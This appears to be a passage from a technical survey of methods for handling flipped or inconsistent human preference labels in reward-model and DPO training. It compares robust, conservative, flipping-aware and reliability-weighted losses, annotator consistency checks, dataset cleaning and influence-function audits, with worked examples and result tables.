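At a 20% flip rate, the loss for the recorded order gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, and the loss for the reverse order gets −0.33. Let T be the loss for a pair in its true order and F the loss in the false order. The label is correct 80% of the time, and the pair then contributes 1.33T − 0.33F. The other 20% of the time, the label is flipped and the pair contributes 1.33F − 0.33T. On average, T is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, which is 1, and F by 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33, which is 0. The average loss is therefore T, the same as it would be with no flipped labels.

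The cancellation holds only on average. For a pair with a margin of 2.2, the corrected loss is −0.63 if the label is intact and 3.04 if it is flipped, although the loss on the true label is 0.1. The variance of the corrected loss is

ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)² × margin²

and it grows without limit as the flip rate approaches one half. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that, for policies with a simple form, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

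| Flip rate | Standard deviation of the loss, as a multiple of the margin | Pairs needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.7 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.1 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2.4 | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.0 | 100 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a developer can drop the division by 1 − 2ε, which keeps the variance bounded and leaves the best policy unchanged. Dropping it makes training steadier but also shrinks the useful signal, so the developer still needs the extra pairs. The last column also gives the factor by which random flips reduce the information in a dataset of close comparisons. The corrected loss restores the size of the margin but can't recover that information.

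Researchers tested robust DPO on GPT-2 Large, a small language model, by having it continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Plain DPO scored 0.88, and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, scored 0.83. When the researchers used the same losses to train a separate reward model and then ran reinforcement learning, robust DPO's unbiased loss still scored highest, at 0.94, but smoothing (0.87) did better than the plain loss (0.78).

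The evidence for robust DPO on real labels is weaker. The flip rate in HH-RLHF is unknown, so the researchers tried four rates and chose 10% because robust DPO was most accurate at that rate on part of the test set. With Llama-2-7B, training improved the win rate by 51% for robust DPO, 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The comparison somewhat favours robust DPO, because the researchers also ran conservative DPO at 10% instead of tuning it separately, and plain DPO has no flip rate to tune.

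Both losses are easy to use. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the current documentation for a public training library, lists the unbiased loss as an option called "robust", and an earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the smoothed loss. For either loss, the developer has to determine the flip rate separately and enter it as a number between 0 and one half.

### A separate flip chance for each pair

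The flipping-aware loss that Xu and colleagues proposed in December 2025 gives each pair its own flip chance. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The brackets hold the formula for random flips, with ε now estimated for that pair.

A logistic regression estimates ε from six numbers: the average of the two answers' lengths, the gap between them, and the same two figures for the answers' log-probabilities and rewards. Swapping the answers changes none of these, so the estimate measures how error-prone a pair is regardless of which answer is labelled as better. After a warm-up that fits the regression using what the policy has learned so far, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. With 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to at least 96.8%, depending on the other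 settings.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip chances are right, the loss has the same best solution as ordinary training on clean labels. They also prove that the regression converges quickly to the right flip chances if the policy already predicts the true preferences. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, so together they don't show that training will reach the right policy and flip chances from a poor start.

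The table gives some of their results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. Accuracy is measured on clean test pairs, and the win rate against the model before preference training.

| Loss | UltraFeedback accuracy, 20% flipped | 40% flipped | HH_Golden win rate, 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 58.6% | 51.9% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 59.0% | 53.9% | 62.3% | 49.1% |
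| Robust DPO | 61.7% | 47.7% | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 69.8% | 70.8% | 82.9% | 78.6% |

These large gains came from a test that suited the method. Xu and colleagues created the errors with another logistic model that used the same kinds of features, flipping the label of every pair to which it gave at least an 80% chance of a flip. This concentrated the flips in pairs with particular features, which is the pattern the loss can learn. In these runs, they restricted the loss to length features so that it couldn't match the source of the errors exactly. Even so, the method's accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (67.2%), perhaps because a larger group of flipped pairs is easier to recognise.

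On unaltered labels, where any errors occurred naturally, the win rates were almost the same as for plain DPO: 66.9% versus 67.0% on UltraFeedback and 88.7% versus 87.0% on HH_Golden. Either those datasets contain few errors of this kind, or the features don't predict them.

### What each loss does with a suspicious label

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards a recorded label when the flip rate is 20%. It covers a surprising label, to which the model gives a probability of 10%, and an unsurprising one, to which the model gives 90%.

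| Loss | Formula for the push | Label at 10% | Label at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 − p | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − p − ε | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε] | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Plain DPO makes a large update when the model gives a label low probability, because the loss treats that label as something the model has yet to learn. Conservative DPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from the weight of every pair's update. Low-probability labels, which are the ones most likely to be flipped, therefore still have a strong effect, while labels the model already gives high probability now cause a small update in the wrong direction.

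Robust DPO pushes the model towards the suspicious label even harder than plain DPO does. If that label is flipped, the individual update is worse, and intact labels elsewhere have to compensate. In 100 pairs like the flight example, 74 labels would favour A and 26 would favour B. Once the model has reached the true 90%, the 74 labels push up by 0.43 each and the 26 push down by 1.23 each. Both total about 32, so the model stays at 90%. Under plain DPO, the totals are 7.4 up and 23.4 down, which pulls the model back towards 74%.

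This works only if the model treats the 100 pairs alike. A large model can memorise individual pairs, most of which are labelled only once. At this flip rate, Robust DPO's push to widen the margin never falls below 0.33, however confident the model is, so training keeps widening the margin on a memorised flipped label. That may be why Robust DPO's accuracy fell below 50% in Xu and colleagues' hardest UltraFeedback test.

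The flipping-aware loss accounts for the chance that the suspicious label is flipped, which is 69% given the model's current belief and the 20% flip rate. An intact label would give a push of 0.9 towards the label, and a flipped one would give a push of 0.1 away from it. Weighted by their chances, these give a net push of 0.31 × 0.9 − 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.21. Across the 100 pairs, the net pushes also balance at 90%. If the estimated flip rate for this pair were 50% instead of 20%, the push would be zero, and above 50% training would move towards the opposite label.

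The drawback is that when the label is right and the model is wrong, training corrects the mistake at less than a quarter of plain DPO's initial speed. If the model learns a bias early on, such as favouring long answers, the loss will treat labels that contradict that bias as probably flipped.

### An error term for each pair

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds an error term δ to each pair's reward margin instead of estimating a flip chance. The chance of the recorded label becomes σ(margin + δ), so a large δ can explain a label that the scores contradict. The loss penalizes each δ by λ times its size, which keeps most of them at exactly zero.

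For a given margin, the best δ has a simple formula:

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − margin, 0)

If λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so any pair that the model ranks against its label gets a δ that brings the total to zero. The suspicious label, with a margin of −2.2, gets a δ of 2.2, and the push on the scores drops from 0.9 to 0.5. More generally, the push is the same as in plain training until it reaches λ, where it is capped, so a flipped label still pulls the model the wrong way, but by at most λ.

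Under their theorem, the learned rewards will be about as accurate as with clean data if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, if 10,000 labels include 100 errors, a million labels might include 1,000, so the error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1%. The theorem doesn't cover a constant error rate, such as 10%. An error term becomes nonzero only when the push on its pair exceeds the penalty, and the theorem sets the penalty at 1 on the scale of the formula above, which no push can reach. Every δ is then zero, and the method becomes ordinary reward-model training. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiently rare errors do little harm even without the error terms, but not that the error terms help.

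The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments. In three simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues generated preference labels from the true reward, introduced three kinds of error, and compared robots trained on these labels with robots trained on the true reward. The method's error terms improved performance in almost every condition. For a four-legged robot whose training labels had many errors on close comparisons, performance rose from 53% to 66% of the true-reward level, although results varied widely between runs.

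When they flipped the clearest pairs instead, both methods did poorly. With a quarter of the pairs in each batch flipped this way, the three robots reached only 8% to 21% of the true-reward level with ordinary training and 16% to 26% with error terms. This is further evidence against Wu's result that flipping close calls does the most damage.

For the language experiments, they trained Llama-2-7B on unaltered data and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge 800 answers per task. Error terms raised the win rate against the model before preference training from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each difference is a little under two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent, so both gains are plausible but not certain.

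The error terms were above zero for 1.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summary data has more wrong labels. Claude did agree less often with the labels whose error terms were above zero. But the percentages depend on λ, which the researchers tuned, so they don't measure the flip rate.

### Reliability weights

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, uses the same likelihood as the flipping-aware loss but sets the flip chance differently. Each pair has a reliability weight w, equal to one minus its flip chance. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 1/2 removes the label's effect, and a weight of 0 trains on the opposite label. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label.

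Training starts with plain DPO. The method then divides each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread, and lowers the weight of any pair whose scaled margin is below a chosen negative cutoff. If the margins have a typical spread of 1, the settings the paper used for its language model would give the suspicious label a weight of 0.64 on the first pass. The push would fall to about 0.07, a third of the push under the flipping-aware loss.

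In simulations, reliability weights had the lowest average error of all the methods tested, but a breakdown of the error shows that no correction can do much about random flips. The error in the overall preference estimate was 0.63 for plain DPO, 0.41 for robust DPO and 0.38 for reliability weights. Most of that improvement was in the size of the scores. The error in direction, which determines how the model ranks answers, was 0.38 for all three, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on the correct labels. The corrections would therefore have barely helped a developer who needs only the ranking, as in best-of-N sampling.

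Reliability weights did much better when the simulated flips affected only very clear preferences (about 97% or more). The method then flagged 95% of the flipped labels and fewer than 1% of the intact ones, and its direction error was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for plain DPO. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer with a corrupted dataset may not have.

Robust and conservative DPO were also tested on the Qwen benchmark from the previous section, where plain DPO's win rate against a clean-label policy fell to 34.5%. Both methods were given the true flip rate.

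| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction at every flip rate, as the flight example would suggest. PLC-DPO, also in the table, was published by Cho and colleagues in August 2026 and uses the standardised margin to divide each pair's influence between three losses. The first follows the recorded label, the second follows the opposite label, and the third penalises a large margin in either direction. The third is for ties, where nobody made a mistake but both answers are about equally good or bad, so neither order deserves a strong push.

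PLC-DPO and reliability weights both kept the win rate above 50% with 30% of the labels flipped, but the measurements don't suggest that they found and repaired the flips. Reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the intact ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, with flipped labels receiving 10% of the correction at a 10% flip rate, 20% at 20% and 30% at 30%. Cho and colleagues report that their method does distinguish flipped pairs from ties, but finding the flips evidently wasn't necessary for it to do well here.

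Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped, so much of their advantage probably comes from a general effect on training, such as preventing extreme margins. The judge was a reward model, so the win rates may also reflect its biases. Neither explanation makes the methods less useful, but the flat win rates are weak evidence that the methods correct flipped labels.

The simpler corrections also did poorly in Cho and colleagues' own comparison, which used UltraFeedback without added flips. Cho's team trained three models and tested each on seven sets of prompts. Conservative DPO lost to plain DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons and robust DPO lost in 14, while PLC-DPO beat plain DPO in 19. A developer who uses either simple correction as a precaution may therefore end up with a slightly worse model.

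### Leaving out inconsistent ratings

Pan and colleagues (May 2026) train a reward model on ratings of single answers instead of pairs. They assume that similar answers should have similar ratings. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. One collection holds the answers with their recorded ratings, and the other holds the same answers with the reward model's predictions. The difference between two items is the distance between their texts, as measured by a fixed language model, plus the gap between the recorded rating and the prediction.

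Ordinary optimal transport has to match every item, including those with wrong ratings. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share κ of the items and leaves out those that match worst, so they have no effect on that training step. For example, a top rating for an empty answer would match poorly if the model gave low scores to all similar answers. The best κ in the tests was roughly one minus the share of wrong ratings, so the developer again needs an estimate of that share.

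Pan and colleagues reduced the ratings in three datasets to high or low and flipped some of the training labels. The average squared error on clean test labels fell as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

The method clearly improves on ordinary training, but only slightly on the best of the other methods. Most of the gain comes from leaving out items, since a version that did this without comparing the texts reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. The researchers trained only a small network on top of an existing reward model's internal features. Those features probably already separate good answers from bad ones, which makes a wrong rating easier to spot than it would be for a model learning from scratch.

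They then used the reward models to train policies. For a Qwen policy, safety scores on three benchmarks rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail against an adversary whose errors form a consistent pattern. If an attacker gave high ratings to every answer that recommends a certain booking agency, the ratings of similar answers would agree, and the method would remove the few honest ratings.

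### The same data from different causes

None of these methods can read the flip rate off the labels for one kind of pair. In the flight example, 74% of the labels favour A, and several explanations fit equally well:

| True preference for A | Flip rate | Labels favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0% | 74% |
| 80% | 10% | 74% |
| 90% | 20% | 74% |
| 100% | 26% | 74% |

Collecting a million more labels in the same way would only confirm the 74%. With ε set to 20%, robust DPO would teach the model a preference of 90%, which is correct if one label in five is flipped but exaggerates a moderate preference if none are.

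Comparing different kinds of pairs can help, given an assumption about how preferences behave. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement should approach 100% as the gap in quality grows. If it levels off at 80% even for the most lopsided pairs, flips could explain the missing 20%. So could a fifth of the annotators sincerely wanting something else. Each method settles the question with an assumption of its own:

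| Method | Assumption | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative and robust DPO | The developer knows the flip rate, and it is the same for every pair | The rate is a guess, or errors cluster |
| Flipping-aware DPO | Flip chances follow length, log-probability and reward | Errors depend on something else, or real preferences vary with the same features |
| Error terms | Wrong labels are rare | A steady share of labels is wrong |
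| Reliability weights and PLC-DPO | Early training points the model in the right direction | Flips have already taught the model a bias |
| SelectiveRM | Similar answers deserve similar ratings | Errors are consistent with each other |

Methods that rely on early training need most labels to be correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that reversing every label and replacing every reliability weight w with 1 − w doesn't change its objective. The method favors the recorded labels over the reversed ones because it starts from plain DPO.

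The same paper calculates how well anyone could identify a flip from one label, even if they knew the true preferences exactly. If flipped and intact labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is 1 / (1 + e^margin), where "margin" means the true preference margin. That is 10% for the flight pair and 38% for a pair with a margin of 0.5. Finding every flip requires margins of about the logarithm of the number of pairs. For HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs that is 12, which is larger than the margin of almost any real comparison.

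Wu objects more basically that losses of this kind assume "the corruption pattern is identifiable and algorithmically correctable", whereas annotators may construct their preferences on the spot, influenced by the page they are looking at. If so, there is no earlier, uncorrupted judgement for the loss to recover.

The objection is right about judgements that depend on context. If no label is flipped and 26% of annotators sincerely prefer B because they want sympathy and a list of options, correcting for a 20% flip rate would reduce their share of the learned preference from 26% to 10%, and correcting for 26% would reduce it to zero. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-tolerant loss, counts both "incorrect or ambiguous preferences" as noise and cites levels of 20% to 40%. A developer who used such a figure as a flip rate would be treating disagreement as error. PLC-DPO's tie option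 partly addresses this problem because it can reduce an ambiguous pair's effect on training without reversing it, but it too relies on the model's own margins to decide which pairs are ambiguous.

The objection doesn't apply to mechanical errors. When a program misreads a score or swaps two answers, a correct record existed, however the annotator reached the judgement. The same is true when the system swaps a choice after the click, which is the kind of corruption Wu's experiment imitates. The practical difficulty is that the developer needs a flip rate and can't work it out from the labels alone. Checking 500 stored labels against the original clicks would provide an estimate. If 100 of them differed, the estimated flip rate would be 20%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points, and robust DPO could use that figure provided that the errors were spread evenly.

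## Finding corrupted labels

A corrected loss needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and it doesn't fix the faulty page or program that produced them. Fixing the cause requires finding the wrong labels, either during collection, in the finished dataset, or through the reward model trained on it. Checks during collection need few resources and can test the annotator and the platform directly. Programs that search a finished dataset tend to flag many correct labels as well as flipped ones, which helps explain why deleting flagged pairs usually works better than reversing them. Tests on a trained reward model can detect a flip rate of 10%, but only with several models or a clean reference for comparison.

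### Checks while annotators are working

The simplest check is to ask an annotator the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people can't rely on remembering their answers. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels would spend another $250 on 500 repeats.

An annotator who picks a favourite with probability p each time gives two matching answers with probability

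p² + (1 − p)²

A preference that holds 75% of the time therefore produces a match only 62.5% of the time. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68% of choices matched, which is consistent with people picking their favourite 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues ask for at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, someone whose true matching rate is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%, so the check can separate a very steady annotator from one who clicks at random but can't make much finer distinctions.

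A low matching rate also doesn't show whether the annotator or the platform is unreliable. If a platform randomly flips one label in ten, a perfectly consistent annotator's labels will match 82% of the time. The rate is the same for an annotator who picks their preferred response 90% of the time on a platform with no faults. If a fault always reverses the same pairs, both labels for each of those pairs will be wrong but will still match.

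Known-answer questions help here. These are pairs in which any attentive person would pick the same answer, such as a correct reply over an empty one. The steady annotator on the faulty platform would appear to fail one in ten of them, while the less decided annotator would pass nearly all. They also expose a fault that always reverses one kind of pair, if the test includes pairs of that kind. But passing them is weak evidence of how someone handles close calls.

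Rewording a question tests whether an annotator's answer depends on the phrasing. For example, "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" should lead to the same choice. Showing the two versions to different annotators needs no extra labels, but any difference in their answers may then come from the annotators rather than the wording. Asking the same annotator both questions avoids this problem but requires more labels.

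Wu recommends tournaments with consistency checks. If an annotator compares three answers in pairs and the recorded labels rank A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one label needs checking. This finds only some flipped labels. When the true order is A, B, C, flipping the label for A and C creates a cycle, but flipping either of the others produces a different consistent order. The check therefore detects a single random flip among the three comparisons in one case out of three.

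A platform could also audit its labels by planting Wu's deliberate swaps on a small share of trials, keeping the real clicks in the file and counting how often annotators object. The share of swaps they catch can be used to estimate how many real errors go unreported. Suppose annotators catch 9% of the planted swaps, and on 0.1% of ordinary pages they report a wrong choice and confirm the error when they see both answers again. If they notice real errors as often as planted ones, about 1.1% of choices are wrong. The audit would be most useful for misclicks, which the platform's log records as real choices. Annotators should confirm each error because Marchant and colleagues' online workers reported a swap 2.4% to 3.9% of the time when nothing was wrong. One drawback is that people who defend a swapped choice may change their later ones.

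### Answers with no opinion behind them

PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, happens to contain repeated questions. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer given without any real opinion. Converse documented the pattern in 1964, finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

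Other swings look more like constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. Another PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes, but for constructed preferences they would ask more specific questions.

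The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion (such as a rating of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words) and one as a real but unsettled view. Because they selected cases with a large gap, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, which partly explains why all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks were classed as non-attitudes.

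Overall, they count 136 of the 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) as inconsistently scored. But the chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of the 136. In the other 71, the replies differed, so giving them different scores wasn't inconsistent.

For reworded questions, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. Averaged over all annotators, the ratings for that pair differed by 15 points, which suggests that the first wording sounded worse.

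For the second pair, about reverse-engineering software, individual ratings by contrast often differed widely, but the averages were almost the same (48 and 49), so the wording did not shift them in a consistent direction. Whether these two versions are equivalent is also debatable, since one includes the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other includes a request for "detailed steps".

Four more pairs served as known-answer questions because one researcher judged one prompt in each pair to be clearly worse. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated that prompt more than 15 points higher than the other.

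### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes only from PluriHarms, and the filter didn't use repeated or reworded questions to check consistency.

Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divided the variation in the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variation in their ratings of random prompts. They treated a high ratio as inconsistency. Then they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority view on whether each prompt scored above 50. They compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the more consistent half.

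The paper's appendix reports the 18.6% as 17 changed verdicts but doesn't state the total. Eleven verdicts also changed when the panels came only from the less consistent half of the annotators, so a comparison with a random half would be needed to show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from mild to horrific. An annotator who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a variance of 800, while one who rates them all 100 has a variance of zero. If the two annotators' ratings on other prompts vary equally, the filter would remove the first annotator, who may have read the prompts more carefully.

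The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of that difference may come from how consistency is measured, because an annotator who rates everything in a harmful theme near 100 has little room to vary within it and will tend to look consistent.

Better measures of consistency would still miss annotators who are consistently wrong. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes every repeated question, and removing less consistent annotators gives that annotator's preference for length more weight. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that consistency checks can't reveal when someone has understood "helpful" differently from everyone else.

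Filtering can also remove honest uncertainty. Someone who leans towards A by 55 to 45 gives matching answers only 50.5% of the time when asked twice, almost the same as someone who clicks at random. If 40 annotators are sure of A and 60 can't decide, about 70% of the labels will favour A. Removing the undecided annotators raises that to 100%, and the reward model learns a certainty that most of the annotators didn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves reward models. They also found that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use these traits to screen for it when recruiting.

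### Searching a finished dataset

After annotation ends, a developer has only the pairs and their labels to work from. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The main ones work as follows.

- Reward-gap filtering trains eight reward models on the dataset itself, each with a different random seed. It averages their reward margins for every pair and treats the lowest 10% to 40% as wrong.
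- A language-model judge, here GPT-4o, scores both answers in random order. A label is suspect if the rejected answer gets the higher score.
- Voting uses six existing reward models that other teams trained. Each votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer higher. One version flags a pair when more than half vote against the label, the other only when all six do.

Each method can then delete the suspect pairs or reverse their labels. The remaining methods select data by other signs of quality, such as prompt complexity. Reward-gap filtering has the same weakness as the losses that rely on early training, because its models are trained on the same labels they are used to check. Voting avoids this problem but introduces any biases the six models share.

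Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets and used DPO to train Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to each trained model's answers.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
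| Judge, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Deleting the pairs flagged by a majority vote scored highest on all four datasets. Five of the methods, including one not shown here, can either delete or reverse the labels they flag, and deleting scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Reversing labels beat doing nothing in three of 20. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had flagged, they found many vague or empty prompts, for which neither ranking of the answers is worth learning.

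Differences of a few tenths in these scores may be chance, since deleting 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of HH-RLHF by reward gap gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. The table uses the best of those four settings for the reward-gap rows, which biases those rows upward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs flagged by a unanimous vote halved the score, but deleting the larger set flagged by a majority vote, which includes all of those pairs, raised it by a third. Unstable training seems a more likely cause than a real effect of the data.

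Yeh and Li also report how often each policy won or tied against the one trained on uncleaned data. Since ties count in favour of cleaning, a rate above 50% doesn't show an improvement. Reversing labels after a majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF gave a rate of 55%, even though the average score halved.

Across five base models, deleting data after a majority vote raised the score in all ten tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It also helped on all four datasets when Llama3-8B was trained with robust DPO, so cleaning was still useful with a corrected loss.

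Yeh and Li attribute the committee's success to pairs in which both answers are bad. A single judge has to pick one and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits and the pair is "more likely to be removed". But if the six votes are independent coin tosses, at least four go against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The committee may do better because it makes fewer mistakes about correct labels.

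### Why most flagged labels can be correct

Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many flipped labels each method catches or how many correct labels it flags. Both numbers matter. Suppose 10% of the labels in a set of 10,000 pairs are flipped, and a program flags 90% of the flipped labels and 15% of the correct ones. It would flag 900 flipped labels and 1,350 correct ones, so most of the labels it flagged would be correct.

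| | Flipped | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,350 | 2,250 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 7,650 | 7,750 |

Only 900 of the 2,250 flagged pairs, or 40%, have flipped labels. The program classifies most flipped labels and most correct labels accurately, but correct labels are nine times as common, so it flags more correct labels by mistake than flipped ones.

The next table shows the effect on the dataset. The last column applies the (1 − 2s)² rule for close comparisons and assumes the remaining errors are random.

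| Action on flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10% | 6,400 |
| Delete | 7,750 | 1.3% | 7,400 |
| Reverse | 10,000 | 14.5% | 5,000 |
| Relabel, with annotators right 90% of the time | 10,000 | 3.3% | 8,700 |

Reversing the flagged labels makes the data worse, because it corrects 900 labels and spoils 1,350. It helps only when more than half of the flagged labels are flipped, which in this example requires a false-alarm rate below 10%. This is probably part of why reversing did so badly in Yeh and Li's tests. Deleting looks good in the table, which treats the 1,350 correct pairs as no different from the rest. In practice, a detector is likely to flag close calls and minority opinions, which deleting would then remove from the data.

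When errors are rarer, a larger share of the pairs this detector flags are false alarms. At the 3% error rate that Argilla found in UltraFeedback, only 16% of the flagged pairs would be mislabeled.

### Tracing the effect of one label

Influence functions allow a more targeted search by estimating how the reward model would have changed if one training pair had carried slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used them in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* to look for labels that favour long or flattering answers.

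The method starts with a reward model trained on the whole dataset and a small set of trusted pairs, whose labels someone has reason to believe. For each training pair, it then calculates

influence = −g(trusted) · H⁻¹ · g(pair)

Here g(pair) is the gradient of the pair's loss, which shows how training on that pair would change the model's weights, and g(trusted) is the gradient of the loss on the whole trusted set. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. If the pair and the trusted set push the weights the same way, the influence is negative, so giving the pair more weight would lower the loss on the trusted set. If they push in opposite directions, the influence is positive and the label is suspect. In the flight example, a trusted set that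 favours concise answers would make a label for the six options suspect.

The calculation was demanding because each gradient contained 42 million numbers. Min and colleagues compressed each one to about 65,000 numbers while roughly preserving the products between gradients. This cut the time to process 100,000 pairs from 29 hours to about 11.

To test the method, they took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. When the trusted set was 2,629 concise answers, the method had an 80% chance of ranking a flipped pair as more suspicious than an intact one. In another set, they flipped 4.2% of the labels to favour flattery, and the chance was 71%. The statistical methods they compared it with reached about 60% at best, and guessing would give 50%. The method worked nearly as well with fifty trusted pairs as with thousands.

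Even so, flipped labels are hard to isolate because they are rare. To catch 80% of the labels flipped towards length, the method had to flag about 34% of the intact ones. Only about 14% of the flagged pairs would then have flipped labels, roughly twice the share in the whole dataset. The method is more useful for producing a short list for people to read than for cleaning a dataset automatically.

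Min and colleagues tested such a list on HH-RLHF with its original labels. Four people, two of them authors, judged the answers in the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random pairs without seeing the labels.

| Trusted set | Sample | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less flattering answers | 100 most suspicious | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less flattering answers | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |
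| Concise answers | 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Concise answers | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Both differences are too large to be due to chance. But "wrong" means only that the new annotators preferred the other answer. The mismatch could come from a misclick in the original data or from annotators disagreeing about how warm a chatbot should be.

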